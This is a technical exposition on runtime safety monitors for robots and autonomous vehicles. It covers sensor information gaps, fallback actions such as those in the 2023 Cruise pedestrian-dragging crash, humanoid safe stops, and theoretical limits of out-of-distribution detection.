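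The colour-only filter usually detected the need to intervene, but its fallback action left the pan where it was. Errors in the model's forecasts may explain this. In tests on recorded movements, the colour-only model wrongly predicted overheating for about one in six safe sequences, compared with about one in 200 for the model with infrared. One of these sequences showed the arm lifting the pan. If a model predicts that the wax will overheat even when the arm lifts the pan, the fallback cannot learn from those predictions that lifting helps.

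A simulation shows how a filter can learn the wrong response. A small vehicle started on a hot disc and had to leave before it overheated. Colour images showed burns only after the vehicle had left the disc, so a filter that used only those images learned to stop the vehicle on the disc, where it overheated without looking burnt. With infrared images, the filter learned to drive the vehicle off in time.

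### Measuring what an image reveals

To find such gaps before a robot is in use, the researchers measure how much an observation X reveals about the safety label Y. They use mutual information:

I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, or the uncertainty about whether a moment is safe before anyone has seen the image. H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Subtracting H(Y|X) from H(Y) and dividing the result by H(Y) gives a score between 0, when the image provides no information about safety, and 1, when it removes all the uncertainty.

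Suppose 10% of moments are unsafe, so the entropy is 0.47 bits. If a camera divides the moments into two equal groups, one completely safe and the other 20% unsafe, the remaining uncertainty is 0.36 bits and the score is about 0.23. The camera's images rule out danger half the time, but they don't show which moments in the other half are unsafe.

In the wax task, the score was 0.221 with colour images and 0.801 with infrared images. The accuracies were much closer, at 87% and 97%. Accuracy can be high whenever failures are rare. In the invented example, a monitor that labelled every moment safe would be right 90% of the time but miss every failure.

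The scores are estimates. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output and measured how much it reduced the uncertainty, so a better classifier might have found more information in the same images. They also had only 40 recordings for the wax task and set aside a tenth of them for the final evaluation. But the difference between the cameras is large and agrees with what the arm did.

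### Training with a sensor that the robot will not have

The third world model received only colour images, but during training it also had to reconstruct the matching infrared images. The finished robot needed only a colour camera, which made this cheaper than the obvious repair of putting an infrared camera on every robot.

The filter built on this model lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but its encoder's mutual information score was only 0.15 because training could not add information to the colour images. The filter had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it still could not detect how hot the wax was.

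The repaired colour-only filter therefore often lifted the pan too early, before the wax reached 70 °C. On the infrared camera's scale of 57 to 77 °C, it intervened at about 67 °C on average, with a standard deviation of around 4 °C. The filter that had infrared at runtime intervened at about 71 °C on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C.

This method also requires someone to have noticed that temperature matters. The team chose an infrared camera for training because they were concerned about overheating. If the hazard had been fumes, reconstructing infrared images might not have helped.

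### The bottle that may be empty

To illustrate a prediction gap, the team used an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. The robot arm tilted it over a plate, and the run counted as a failure if more than five grains fell out. A colour camera showed the grains once they had fallen, but not whether the bottle held any rice. A touch sensor on the gripper gave some indication of whether it did.

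The mutual information score did not reveal this gap. Colour images scored 0.962 because they showed very well whether rice had already spilled. The gap was also barely visible in a test of forecasts on recorded movements, where the models with and without touch were each right about 98% of the time. Most of these forecasts were easy, but when the two models disagreed, the one with touch was right about three quarters of the time.

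When the arm tilted a full bottle 50 times, the colour-only model gave a failure probability below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. The model with touch did so for only one.

Half of the bottles in the training data were empty, so a well-calibrated colour-only model would have put the risk of such a tilt at around 50%. Part of the problem was that the model underestimated this risk. But even with an accurate estimate, the monitor could not have determined whether the bottle was empty.

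The researchers corrected the optimism with conformal calibration, using the 50 recorded spills to choose a threshold that should let through at most about 12% of new ones. With the touch model, the monitor blocked any movement with a predicted risk of 24% or more. The threshold for the colour-only model had to be 2%, because that model predicted a risk of about 2% or less for six of the 50 spills.

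They then ran each monitor 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one.

| Monitor | Full bottle: pours allowed | Empty bottle: pours allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 14% | 18% |
| Colour and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both monitors let through 14% of the spills, close to the target, but the colour-only monitor blocked 82% of the harmless movements with the empty bottle, more than twice as many as the monitor with touch. Designers can always reduce misses by lowering the threshold. If the state lacks the relevant information, however, the monitor will block safe and unsafe actions almost equally often.

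### When safe and unsafe situations share a state

If the images of full and empty bottles look the same until the rice falls out, any threshold allows the same share of movements with each. The share allowed with full bottles is the miss rate, and the share blocked with empty bottles is the false-alarm rate, so the two must add up to 100%. The colour-only monitor came close to that, with rates of 14% and 82%, a total of 96%. With touch, the total fell to 54%.

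The same trade-off arises when a camera shows the hazard but the encoder discards it. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* tested this with a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze that had a block in a random place. The camera images showed the block, but the ball's position and speed readings gave no information about it. The filter checked each proposed action, a series of five short pushes, and replaced it with braking if it seemed dangerous. An action counted as hazardous if the ball touched a wall or the block during the pushes or the braking that followed.

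To test whether the latent state tracked the block, the researchers made 600 pairs of scenes. The ball and the proposed action were the same in both scenes of a pair, but the block was in a different place, so the action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. A world model trained without safety labels produced almost identical latent states for both scenes. The filter built on it rejected the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. Its miss rate on these pairs was therefore 19% and its false-alarm rate 81%.

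### Why an encoder discards what the camera sees

Training did not strongly push the encoder to keep the block. This kind of world model learns by predicting its own next latent state, and it can do that very well by dropping whatever is hard to predict. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* that a model can reach the lowest possible training loss while discarding every unstable part of a system, where small disturbances grow unless the controller corrects them.

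Suppose a machine has two quantities, one that halves at every step and one that doubles. An encoder that keeps only the first can predict its next value perfectly. It also passes the usual safeguard against useless encoders, which requires the latent states to differ from one another. But the discarded quantity grows about a thousandfold in ten steps.

Toso and colleagues fix this by also training the model to infer the robot's actions from the latent states before and after them, so the latent states need to keep whatever those actions changed. For linear systems, they prove that if the model reconstructs the actions perfectly and the training actions are varied enough, the latent state preserves everything the actions can influence within the chosen number of steps.

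The world model in the maze already had this extra task but still lost track of the block, probably because the ball's pushes never moved it. The model could usually work out the pushes without knowing where the block was. The extra task helps a model keep track of what the robot can change, but a robot can also collide with things it can't move.

### Measuring the cost of a poor state

Scene pairs require a simulator in which researchers can move the hazard around. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* also proposes a measure that needs only recorded actions with safety labels. Two recordings rarely have exactly the same latent state, so the method groups similar states and actions into cells. It then calculates the overlap:

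overlap = safe actions in cells that also contain a hazard / all safe actions

Suppose there are 100 safe actions in three cells. The first cell contains 50 of them and no hazards, the second contains 30 and one hazard, and the third contains 20 and ten hazards. Half of the safe actions share a cell with a hazard, so the overlap is 50%. To block every recorded hazard, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse every action in the second and third cells, including the 50 safe ones.

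The overlap depends on cell size because larger cells are more likely to contain a hazard, so it is useful for comparing encoders only at the same cell size. A trained filter can also make finer distinctions within a cell, so the overlap can overestimate how many safe actions the filter refuses.

The researchers used the overlap to compare the three designs from the first section, which differ in where the safety labels enter training. They calibrated all three filters to accept about 2% of hazards.

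| Where the labels enter | Overlap | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the finished world model | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| World model's own training | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate encoder, trained on the labels alone | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

At nearly the same miss rate, the filter with the separate encoder refused about half as many safe actions as the others. Its advantage was larger when the limit on missed hazards was stricter. With a limit of 0.2%, it refused 28% of safe actions, while the others refused 67% and 64%. All three refused about 4% when the limit was 20%.

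The first filter met the 2% target for hazards as a whole, but it missed 15.3% of the hazards that existed only because of the block. Most hazards had other causes, and the filter caught enough of those to keep the overall miss rate low. The calibration guarantees only an average miss rate, so the guarantee can hold even if the monitor misses almost every hazard of one kind. Designers can detect this by counting misses separately for each kind of hazard, but only for the kinds they have thought to label.

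Adding the labels to the world model's own training helped very little. The resulting filter distinguished the two scenes in 10% of the pairs, compared with 86% for the separate encoder. But the separate encoder can recover only what is in the camera images, so it could learn to detect the block in the maze but not the temperature of the wax.

The researchers then let a planner steer the ball to a goal with each filter in turn. Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all runs ended in a collision with a wall or the block. With the filter that used the separate encoder, it again reached 72%, and only 7% of runs ended in a collision. With the other two filters, collisions fell to 4% and 1%, but the planner reached only 39% and 32% of the goals. These filters had fewer collisions partly because they left the ball stuck in most runs. The separate encoder gave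 the best balance between reaching goals and avoiding collisions.

These results come from a single simulated maze, and the researchers trained each of the first two encoders only once. The refusal rates also reflect how well the classifiers learned. A classifier that received the exact positions of the ball and the block had all the information it needed, but it still refused 26% of safe actions, more than the classifier that used the separate encoder.

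### When a margin can cover a missing variable

A missing variable doesn't always make a monitor useless. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, work out when a safety margin can make up for it. They consider all the physical states that the encoder turns into the same latent state, and choose one as a reference. The fibre defect, D, is the largest amount by which any of the others is less safe than the reference. If the monitor does not overstate the safety of the reference state, then

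true safety ≥ reported safety − D

For example, suppose the cart's monitor reports how much room the cart would have to spare if it were empty. The monitor has no variable for cargo, but the heaviest permitted load lengthens the stopping distance by 0.5 m. D is then 0.5 m, so a reported 0.7 m guarantees at least 0.2 m of actual room to spare. The designers need a further margin for errors in the dynamics model.

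A margin works here because the effect of the cargo is limited. Mootz and colleagues also construct a system in which no finite margin is large enough, because the harm can grow without limit. The encoder keeps one quantity, which stays constant, and discards another, which grows exponentially unless it starts at exactly zero. Suppose the discarded quantity starts at 0.01, grows at a rate of 1 per second and causes harm when it reaches 1. The harm comes after 4.6 seconds. Throughout that time, the latent state is the same as in a run where the discarded quantity stays at zero, and the model predicts it with zero error.

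The cargo margin was possible only because somebody knew that cargo affects braking and had set a maximum load. Likewise, if the hotplate cannot get hotter than 70 °C, the monitor doesn't need to measure the wax's temperature, because the wax can't reach 72 °C. If the hotplate can reach 200 °C, a monitor that can neither measure nor limit the wax's temperature would have to keep the pan off the plate.

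## When the fallback action does the harm

The colour-only wax filter intervened but left the pan on the hotplate. The theorem behind safety filters rules out such failures by assuming that the fallback is safe from every state where the monitor might use it.

The safety value V does not test this, because it assumes the best available action at every step. A machine with a fixed fallback b needs a stricter value:

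V_b(s) = min{ l(s), V_b(f(s, b(s))) }

Here b(s) is the action that the fallback prescribes in state s. The formula has no maximum over actions, because the machine will follow the fallback even if a better action exists. For the cart rolling towards a wall, V and V_b are equal, because the fallback, full braking, is the best action. If the cart is on a railway crossing with a train approaching, V may be positive because the cart could drive on, while V_b is negative because the fallback stops it on the rails.

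The monitor calculates V_b with the same dynamics model f and margin l that it uses to judge the proposed action, so an error in either can make a harmful fallback look safe. If the alarm was about unreliable forecasts, the monitor has to pick a replacement action using the same model that produced them. The fallback must also work with the sensors and motors that still function, and end in a state the machine can maintain, so hovering is a poor fallback for a drone that is running out of battery.

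### The Cruise accident

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, reconstructed the accident in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator. Stanford CIS (2024), a centre at Stanford Law School, notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that the published version is heavily redacted. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, used the same material but judged the car's behaviour more harshly.

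The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver had set off side by side from a green light. A woman crossing the far side of the junction against her signal walked across the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The robotaxi's software tracked her and the Nissan correctly, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either of them would enter the robotaxi's path, not whether they would hit each other, so it did not account for a collision in the next lane spreading into its own. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did.

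The pedestrian tumbled over the Nissan and landed in the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before the second impact. The software had tracked her reliably while she walked, but its tracking became intermittent within a second of the first collision. It braked because it had detected something in the road ahead, but it began only 0.25 seconds before contact. The car had slowed from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when it hit her.

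Cruise said that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent concluded more cautiously that the car might not have been able to avoid her and that a human driver probably could not have. But it also calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact would have prevented the collision, and Koopman concludes that the car could physically have stopped in time. She landed at that moment, so the calculation allows no time for the car to recognize her. It is stronger evidence about the car's behavior in the previous two seconds, when its cameras had a view of a person being hit in the next lane and it did not slow down. Koopman also objects that the car sped up by 8 mph while she was crossing its lane, which may have broken a California traffic rule.

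After the impact, the software selected a fallback based partly on where on the car the collision had occurred. It worked this out from the object's last tracked position, on the assumption that this showed where the object was. That assumption failed because the laser scanners detected only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

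The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but its response to a side impact was to pull over to the outermost lane. Failing to recognize her as a pedestrian did not affect this response, because the software treats a collision with any object other than a vehicle as if the car had hit a person. Moving the car after such a collision makes sense only if nobody struck from the side can be underneath.

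The left front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after contact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again. It was already in the outermost lane and did not need to go any further, but its map had mislabelled the lane's edge. Cruise counts the map error as a contributing factor. Koopman replies that such a system has to cope with map errors, because there will always be some.

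Her feet and lower legs were visible to a left-side camera throughout the dragging. The software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them. A check on the wheels ended the manoeuvre. Her body was resisting the car's motion, so one rear wheel's rotation no longer matched the others, and 5.8 seconds after the impact the software treated the mismatch as a vehicle fault. Exponent describes the response as an immediate stop. Koopman points out that Cruise's definition of that fault level calls for gradual slowing, and the car did take another three seconds to stop from at most 7.7 mph. He notes that without the fault, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

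Engineers call the intended result of a pull-over a "minimal risk condition". According to Koopman, the standard that defines the term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. Getting out of traffic is still a reasonable aim, since a car left in a lane can cause another collision or hold up an ambulance. Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise cars for blocking streets may have influenced the design.

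In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to update their software. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) describes the defect as a collision detector that could make the car pull over when it should stay put, for example after hitting someone low on the ground. Cruise said that with the update the car would have stayed still on 2 October, but this is a company's judgement of its own repair, like Uber's replay of the Tempe crash. The recall addressed what the car did after a collision, but not its failure to anticipate one in the next lane. Cruise had ceased operations by the time the *ODI Resume* closed NHTSA's investigation.

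### Machines that cannot simply stop

Standing still would have been the right fallback in San Francisco, but it can do harm elsewhere. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* that an abrupt stop may spill a hot drink, a dropped object may hurt someone, and a robot that freezes in mid-movement may lose its balance. They also describe a robot moving a lamp whose cord is caught around a glass pitcher. Stopping abruptly may protect the robot's arm but leave the cord pulling on the pitcher.

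Carrying a hot drink can leave the cart with no safe way to brake. Suppose the cup is 8 cm wide and filled with hot tea to half a centimetre below the rim. When the cart brakes at a steady rate a, the surface of the tea tilts with a slope of a/9.8, so it rises at the front by 4 × a/9.8 cm. The tea reaches the rim when a is about 1.2 m/s², and sloshing lowers that limit. Now suppose a person steps out 1.3 m ahead while the cart is moving at 2 m/s. Full braking at 2 m/s² stops the cart after 1 m but throws tea towards the person. Braking at 1.2 m/s² keeps the tea in the cup if it does not slosh, but the cart needs 1.67 m to stop, so it hits the person at 0.94 m/s.

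Neither fallback is harmless from this state. To prevent the harm, the monitor would have had to keep the cart below about 1.75 m/s, which it would do only if its state included the tea. Tsai and colleagues describe a similar case in which a robot delivers either an empty container or a full one. The robot's usual stop works with the empty container, but with the full one it should protect the person first and then limit the spill.

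Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, use a model of the liquid's motion to calculate the quickest stop that does not spill. Tsai and colleagues cite one of Hynninen and Kyrki's tests with a robot arm carrying water. An ordinary emergency stop took 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. The stop that accounted for the liquid took 0.87 seconds and limited the tilt to 5.3 degrees. The extra 0.14 seconds matters little unless a person is already within reach of the arm. The method also depends on knowing that the container holds liquid, and a camera may not reveal this, as with the opaque bottle in the previous section.

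Tsai and colleagues propose tracking two properties throughout a task. Protection validity means that the monitor's constraints still express what has to be protected, and protection viability means that the robot still has a way to meet them. Filling the cup can undermine both, because it adds a hazard and makes the usual stop unsafe. They also distinguish failing a task from failing to protect people. A robot has safely abandoned a delivery only once it has put the container down or otherwise made it stable. Their position paper reports no new experiments and assumes that the robot still has enough information, time and control to act safely. If the robot does not, the aim becomes limiting the harm.

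### Choosing between fallbacks

If no single fallback is safe everywhere, designers can provide several and let the monitor choose. Walking robots need this choice because cutting the power makes them fall. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore treats an emergency stop as a controller that must keep the robot balanced, and trains a monitor in simulation to predict whether that controller will succeed.

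*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) adds a second option for when the robot is unlikely to stop upright. One network estimates the probability that the stopping controller will bring the robot to a standing stop. Another learns a reach-avoid value, which indicates whether the robot can come to rest before it tilts or sinks too far. If both have been favourable over the last few readings, the robot tries to stop upright. Otherwise, it switches to a damping mode, in which the motors only resist movement as the robot goes down.

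The team trained the system on a simulated humanoid that walked and ran, then started it in 179,650 poses and speeds taken from recordings of people. The stopping controller succeeded in 96.4% of these runs, and its speed limit was around 2 to 3 m/s. The monitor approved only 3.89% of the stops that would have failed, and 99.78% of the stops it approved succeeded. If both figures describe the same runs, it also refused about a third of the stops that would have worked. These false alarms make the robot fall when it could have stayed on its feet, while false alarms from most monitors waste time.

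Long and colleagues also triggered stops near the most dangerous moment of 59 simulated movements, such as running and dancing. Only 9 of 510 attempts failed for movements with low danger values, compared with 45 of 50 for those with the highest. The estimate therefore ranks the danger well, but by the time it is high, it may be too late for a good option. The networks receive no camera images, so they can predict whether the robot will fall but can't detect a child standing where it will land.

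Cruise's car also had several fallbacks, including its responses to collisions and five levels of response to faults, which ranged from finishing the day's work to stopping quickly in its lane. Having several fallbacks helps only if the monitor can identify the situation, and in this accident it had to do so just after the car lost track of the person it had hit.

When the situation is unclear, the choice should depend on how bad each possible mistake would be. If designers count dragging a person as 1,000 times worse than blocking a lane, the car should pull over only if the chance that somebody is underneath is below one in 1,000. A single estimate of the point of impact, based on a glimpse of a leg, could hardly justify that confidence. This rule still requires a defensible probability, and designers who have considered that a person might be under the car.

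### Keeping a safe fallback within reach

In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone criticized earlier designs for assuming that some fallback, such as handing over to a person, would always be safe. Their example is a delivery drone that detects obstacles with a neural network. If the network becomes unreliable, the drone should land, but landing at once could bring it down in trees or on a road.

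They therefore define a recovery set, a group of states in which the machine can remain safe without the failed sensor. For the drone, this could be standing still in a field. In each cycle, the planner calculates a normal plan and a fallback plan that reaches the recovery set within a fixed number of steps. The fallback plan may use only measurements that still work when the network fails. The planner changes the normal route only as much as needed to keep a landing site within reach. They use conformal calibration to set a separate alarm that triggers the switch to the fallback plan.

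Sinha and colleagues tested the alarm and the fallback on a simulated aircraft that steered along a runway using camera images. Its neural network had been trained on images from clear mornings. Without the fallback, the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 demonstration runs when rain began. With the fallback, they report that the aircraft operated safely with few false alarms, and that this took far fewer examples than they had needed to train the network.

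Cruise's pull-over would have failed the paper's test, because it relied on the same perception system that had just lost track of the pedestrian. Staying put needed neither the tracker nor the map. But the method makes demanding assumptions. The designers must know the dynamics and a bound on the disturbances, the remaining measurements must stay accurate, and the calibration needs examples of the failure. The designers must also choose the recovery set correctly. A field that was empty when they chose it may have people in it when the drone comes down, and the drone may not detect them because it has just lost its obstacle detector.

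A monitor can also check the fallback again just before using it. UNISafe does this and halts the robot if its ensemble's predictions disagree about the fallback as well. This assumes that the predictions will disagree when the fallback is dangerous and that halting is harmless. The second assumption is reasonable for an arm resting beside a tower of blocks but not for a humanoid in mid-stride.

### Handing over to a person

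A person may recognize a situation that the software cannot classify. Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman argues that the robotaxi should have waited for Cruise's remote staff, who connected to it within about five seconds of the collision. By then, the car had been dragging the woman for up to three seconds.

A remote operator who connects quickly may still make a bad decision. Notes from later interviews suggest that a remote operator could see and hear the bumps as the car moved. Yet Cruise first logged the accident as a minor collision, based on the remote centre's description, and upgraded it more than an hour and a half later. Even an operator in the driving seat may not be watching the road, as in the Tempe crash.

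A handover assumes that the person is paying attention, receives the right information and has time to act on it. The machine also needs something safe to do while it waits. Cruise's car could have stood still for a minute, though it would have blocked a lane, but a humanoid that is losing its balance cannot wait that long.

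## Can a monitor flag a harm it was never told about?

Most of the repairs so far, such as the infrared camera for the hotplate, began with somebody who knew about the hazard. A monitor that could flag harms nobody had listed would not need this foresight. But its inputs may be the same whether or not harm is coming, and even complete inputs may not show whether anybody will mind the result.

### When harm and safety look alike

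Compare a world in which the robot's next action is harmless with one in which it does harm. Let x stand for everything the monitor receives, including all the sensor readings so far and the proposed action. Let P(x) be the probability of x in the harmless world and Q(x) its probability in the harmful one. The monitor raises an alarm on input x with some probability a(x), which is 0 or 1 if it follows a fixed rule. Its error rates are then

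false-alarm rate = Σ P(x) a(x)

miss rate = 1 − Σ Q(x) a(x)

where the sums run over all possible inputs. Adding the two lines gives

miss rate + false-alarm rate = 1 − Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) a(x)

The last sum is as large as possible when the monitor always raises the alarm on inputs that are more likely in the harmful world and never on any others. Statisticians call this largest value the total variation distance between P and Q, or TV. It is 0 when the two worlds produce the same inputs equally often, and 1 when no input can occur in both. Therefore, for every monitor,

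miss rate + false-alarm rate ≥ 1 − TV

If a monitor's inputs are identical in harmful and harmless cases, the total variation distance (TV) between them is 0, so a monitor that catches 95% of the harms must also raise the alarm in at least 95% of the harmless cases. The monitor that watched an opaque bottle with only a colour camera came close to this limit.

Usually the monitor's inputs differ a little between harmful and harmless cases. Suppose a robot carries parcels, and a parcel with a cracked vase inside rattles 40% of the time when the robot lifts it, while one with an intact vase rattles 10% of the time. The total variation distance is 0.3, so the miss rate and false-alarm rate must add up to at least 70%. A monitor that stops the robot for every rattle meets this limit exactly, with 60% misses and 10% false alarms. To catch 95% of the cracked vases, it would also have to stop for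 eleven out of twelve silent parcels, picked at random, which would raise its false-alarm rate to 92.5%. The bound would allow a rate as low as 65%, so the false-alarm rate needed for few misses can be well above the bound.

The proof holds however the monitor works and whatever its designers know, even if they have listed cracked vases as a harm and know both probabilities exactly. Only a different input can help. If the robot shakes each parcel ten times and the shakes are independent tests, TV rises to 0.76. A monitor that raises an alarm after three or more rattles then misses 17% of the cracked vases and stops 7% of the sound parcels.

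Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, describe the best that a monitor can do with limited inputs. Their example is an aircraft approaching a runway where ground vehicles are moving. If accuracy is measured by squared error, the ideal monitor considers every course of events that fits its observations and reports the average risk, weighted by probability. If half of the landings with the same camera record are safe and the other half end in a collision, it reports a 50% risk for all of them. That average is correct, but the pilot can't tell from it whether this landing will end in a collision. Skurka and colleagues acknowledge that even the ideal monitor can misjudge the risk for this reason.

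Their ideal monitor also needs a safety specification, so somebody has to decide which risk it estimates. Here, the specification is a minimum distance between the aircraft and the ground traffic.

### When two people disagree about the same events

Two people share a desk and watch a robot clear it. The robot gathers the scattered papers into a neat stack. This pleases one of them, but the other had laid the papers out in the order she meant to file them, and that order is now lost.

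Suppose the monitor has a perfect record e of the clearing, down to the position of every sheet at every moment. From e, the monitor gives a verdict h(e), either "harmful" or "harmless". The correct verdict is "harmless" for one owner and "harmful" for the other, but e is the same for both, so h(e) is wrong for one of them. A better camera would not help, because the record is already complete.

Preferences leave physical evidence. The woman may have told a colleague about her filing system, and her face fell when she saw the stack. A monitor with access to such evidence could assess the robot's action separately for each owner, so part of the problem is missing information. But somebody still has to specify that a person's objection is evidence of harm, and whose objection counts. Blocking the action doesn't avoid that choice, because the other owner may complain about the mess if the robot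 leaves the papers alone.

The robot could also ask before it starts. But if it asks whether it may tidy the desk, the woman may say yes because she expects it to wipe around her papers. To get a useful answer, the robot would have to ask whether the order of the papers matters, and its designers would have to have thought of order as something that could matter.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as harmful

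A common reply is that a monitor can catch harms it doesn't recognize by flagging any input unlike its training data, which engineers call out-of-distribution (OOD). UNISafe, which treats disagreement between networks as a hazard, is a novelty alarm of this kind. The table shows how such an alarm would perform on the desk if it detected novelty perfectly.

| Situation | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
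| Familiar and harmless | The robot puts an empty mug on a tray, as it has done many times | No alarm, correctly |
| Familiar and harmful | It stacks papers whose order mattered | Miss |
| Unfamiliar and harmless | It moves a purple lamp, the first it has ever handled | False alarm |
| Unfamiliar and harmful | It squeezes a phone with a swollen battery | Correct alarm |

Novelty alarms are useful when most harms are unfamiliar and most unfamiliar things are harmful. This depends on the robot's surroundings. In a sealed factory cell, where nothing should change, a strange object is good evidence of trouble, but in a home, people bring in harmless new objects every day.

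In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured how many mistakes by image classifiers a perfect novelty detector would stop. They could simulate such a detector because they knew which test images came from the familiar dataset and which they had added. In most of the 18 tests with new kinds of object, more than 7% of the mistakes got through, because the classifier had also misjudged familiar images. The detector let through an even larger share when the new images were altered versions of familiar ones.

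A detector that perfectly identifies unfamiliar images can also reject correct answers. One classifier correctly classified 93.7% of the original photographs and 80.4% of the same photographs brightened by a factor of two. A detector that counted the brightened photographs as unfamiliar would reject about four correct answers for every mistake. At a factor of four, accuracy fell to 37.9%, so rejecting the images would make more sense. No sharp line separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, and Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should test monitors on whether they catch mistakes.

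This is good advice for a classifier, where every image has a correct label. It helps less with unlisted harms, because researchers need examples that somebody has already marked as wrong to count a monitor's misses.

Some monitors combine several checks. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The monitor first checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the permitted limits for an approach. Then it compares the image's brightness, saturation and two other properties with those of the training images. After the network has run, the monitor compares the network's internal activity with the activity recorded during correct detections.

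The first check is necessary because conditions can be familiar from training and still be forbidden. Only about 64% of the 12,212 images in the original training set showed an approach within the limits, so training on all of them would have made forbidden approaches familiar to the network. Dario and colleagues removed the others before training. The last check is for mistakes on familiar images, which they say can rarely be explained.

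Similarly, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction if the network's internal state lacks the features that its predictions normally rely on, even if the image looks normal and the network is confident. Such checks can catch some errors in the second row of the table. But they test whether the network has located the runway, and a correctly located runway may be closed. In the same way, the robot at the desk recognized every sheet of paper and moved each one as planned.

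### What novelty detectors measure

Many real novelty detectors use a network built for another task, and flag an input when its internal features are unusual or the network's answer is uncertain. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither sign shows whether the input is new. In one demonstration, they trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A standard detector based on the network's features scored 0.537, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that it ranks every dog as stranger than every familiar image. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two largely overlapped.

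The error bound also applies to a detector that sees only an image's features. Processing an image cannot increase the total variation distance between two worlds, so such a detector can never do better than the best one that sees the whole image. To estimate how much information these features had lost, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on features from both familiar and new images, although a real detector never has the new images to train on. Even this classifier could not cleanly separate the harder sets of new images from the familiar ones.

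Where the features did contain the difference, the detector often failed to use it. Keeping only the most informative features raised the scores of one common method by more than ten percentage points on average. But the features that worked best for one set of new images made the method worse at detecting others. Designers would need to know what kind of novelty to expect before they could choose the features, and a novelty alarm is meant to work without that knowledge.

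Li and colleagues also argue that larger models, ensembles and training on sample outliers do not fix the basic mismatch. Their demonstrations use image classifiers, so they do not show how often a robot's world model would fail in the same way. But the world model that lost track of the block in the maze had a similar fault.

### When novelty can be detected at all

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied novelty detection without assuming any particular detector. They call it learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar data, gets as close as you like to the lowest possible error as the data grow. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and novel inputs that the designers consider possible.

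Fang and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, no algorithm can succeed at detecting novel inputs if every combination of familiar and novel data is possible. One reason is that the same input can be either familiar or novel. The best response then depends on how often it is novel, and the familiar data contain no information about that.

Fang and colleagues prove that, even when familiar and novel inputs do not overlap, detectors based on common neural networks can learn to recognise novelty only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital cameras meet this condition, but the number of possible grey images of just 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has more than 24,000 digits. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to detectors that only rank inputs by how strange they are, and found impossibility results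 there as well.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result by disproving a conjecture from the 2022 paper that novelty is learnable under certain conditions if the set of possible detection rules is simple enough. Their counterexample is a set of rules, each of which accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. No matter how many accepted numbers the algorithm is given, infinitely many candidates for the excluded number remain.

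They also calculated a limit on what an algorithm can guarantee when it can assume only that familiar and novel inputs never overlap. If a share α of the inputs is novel, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) in every such case. For α = 10%, the limit is 9%, while a monitor that never raised an alarm would have an error of 10%.

The positive results require a further assumption. One that works is that every novel input differs from every familiar one by more than a known distance τ. The monitor can then accept anything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. Suppose a gripper has recorded temperatures of 20, 27 and 34 °C in normal use, and its designers know that every hazard produces a reading more than 5 °C away from any normal one. The monitor accepts everything from 15 to 39 °C, so it raises an alarm at 45 °C, whatever the cause. If the gripper had recorded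 only 20 and 34 °C, the monitor would also have rejected a harmless 27 °C.

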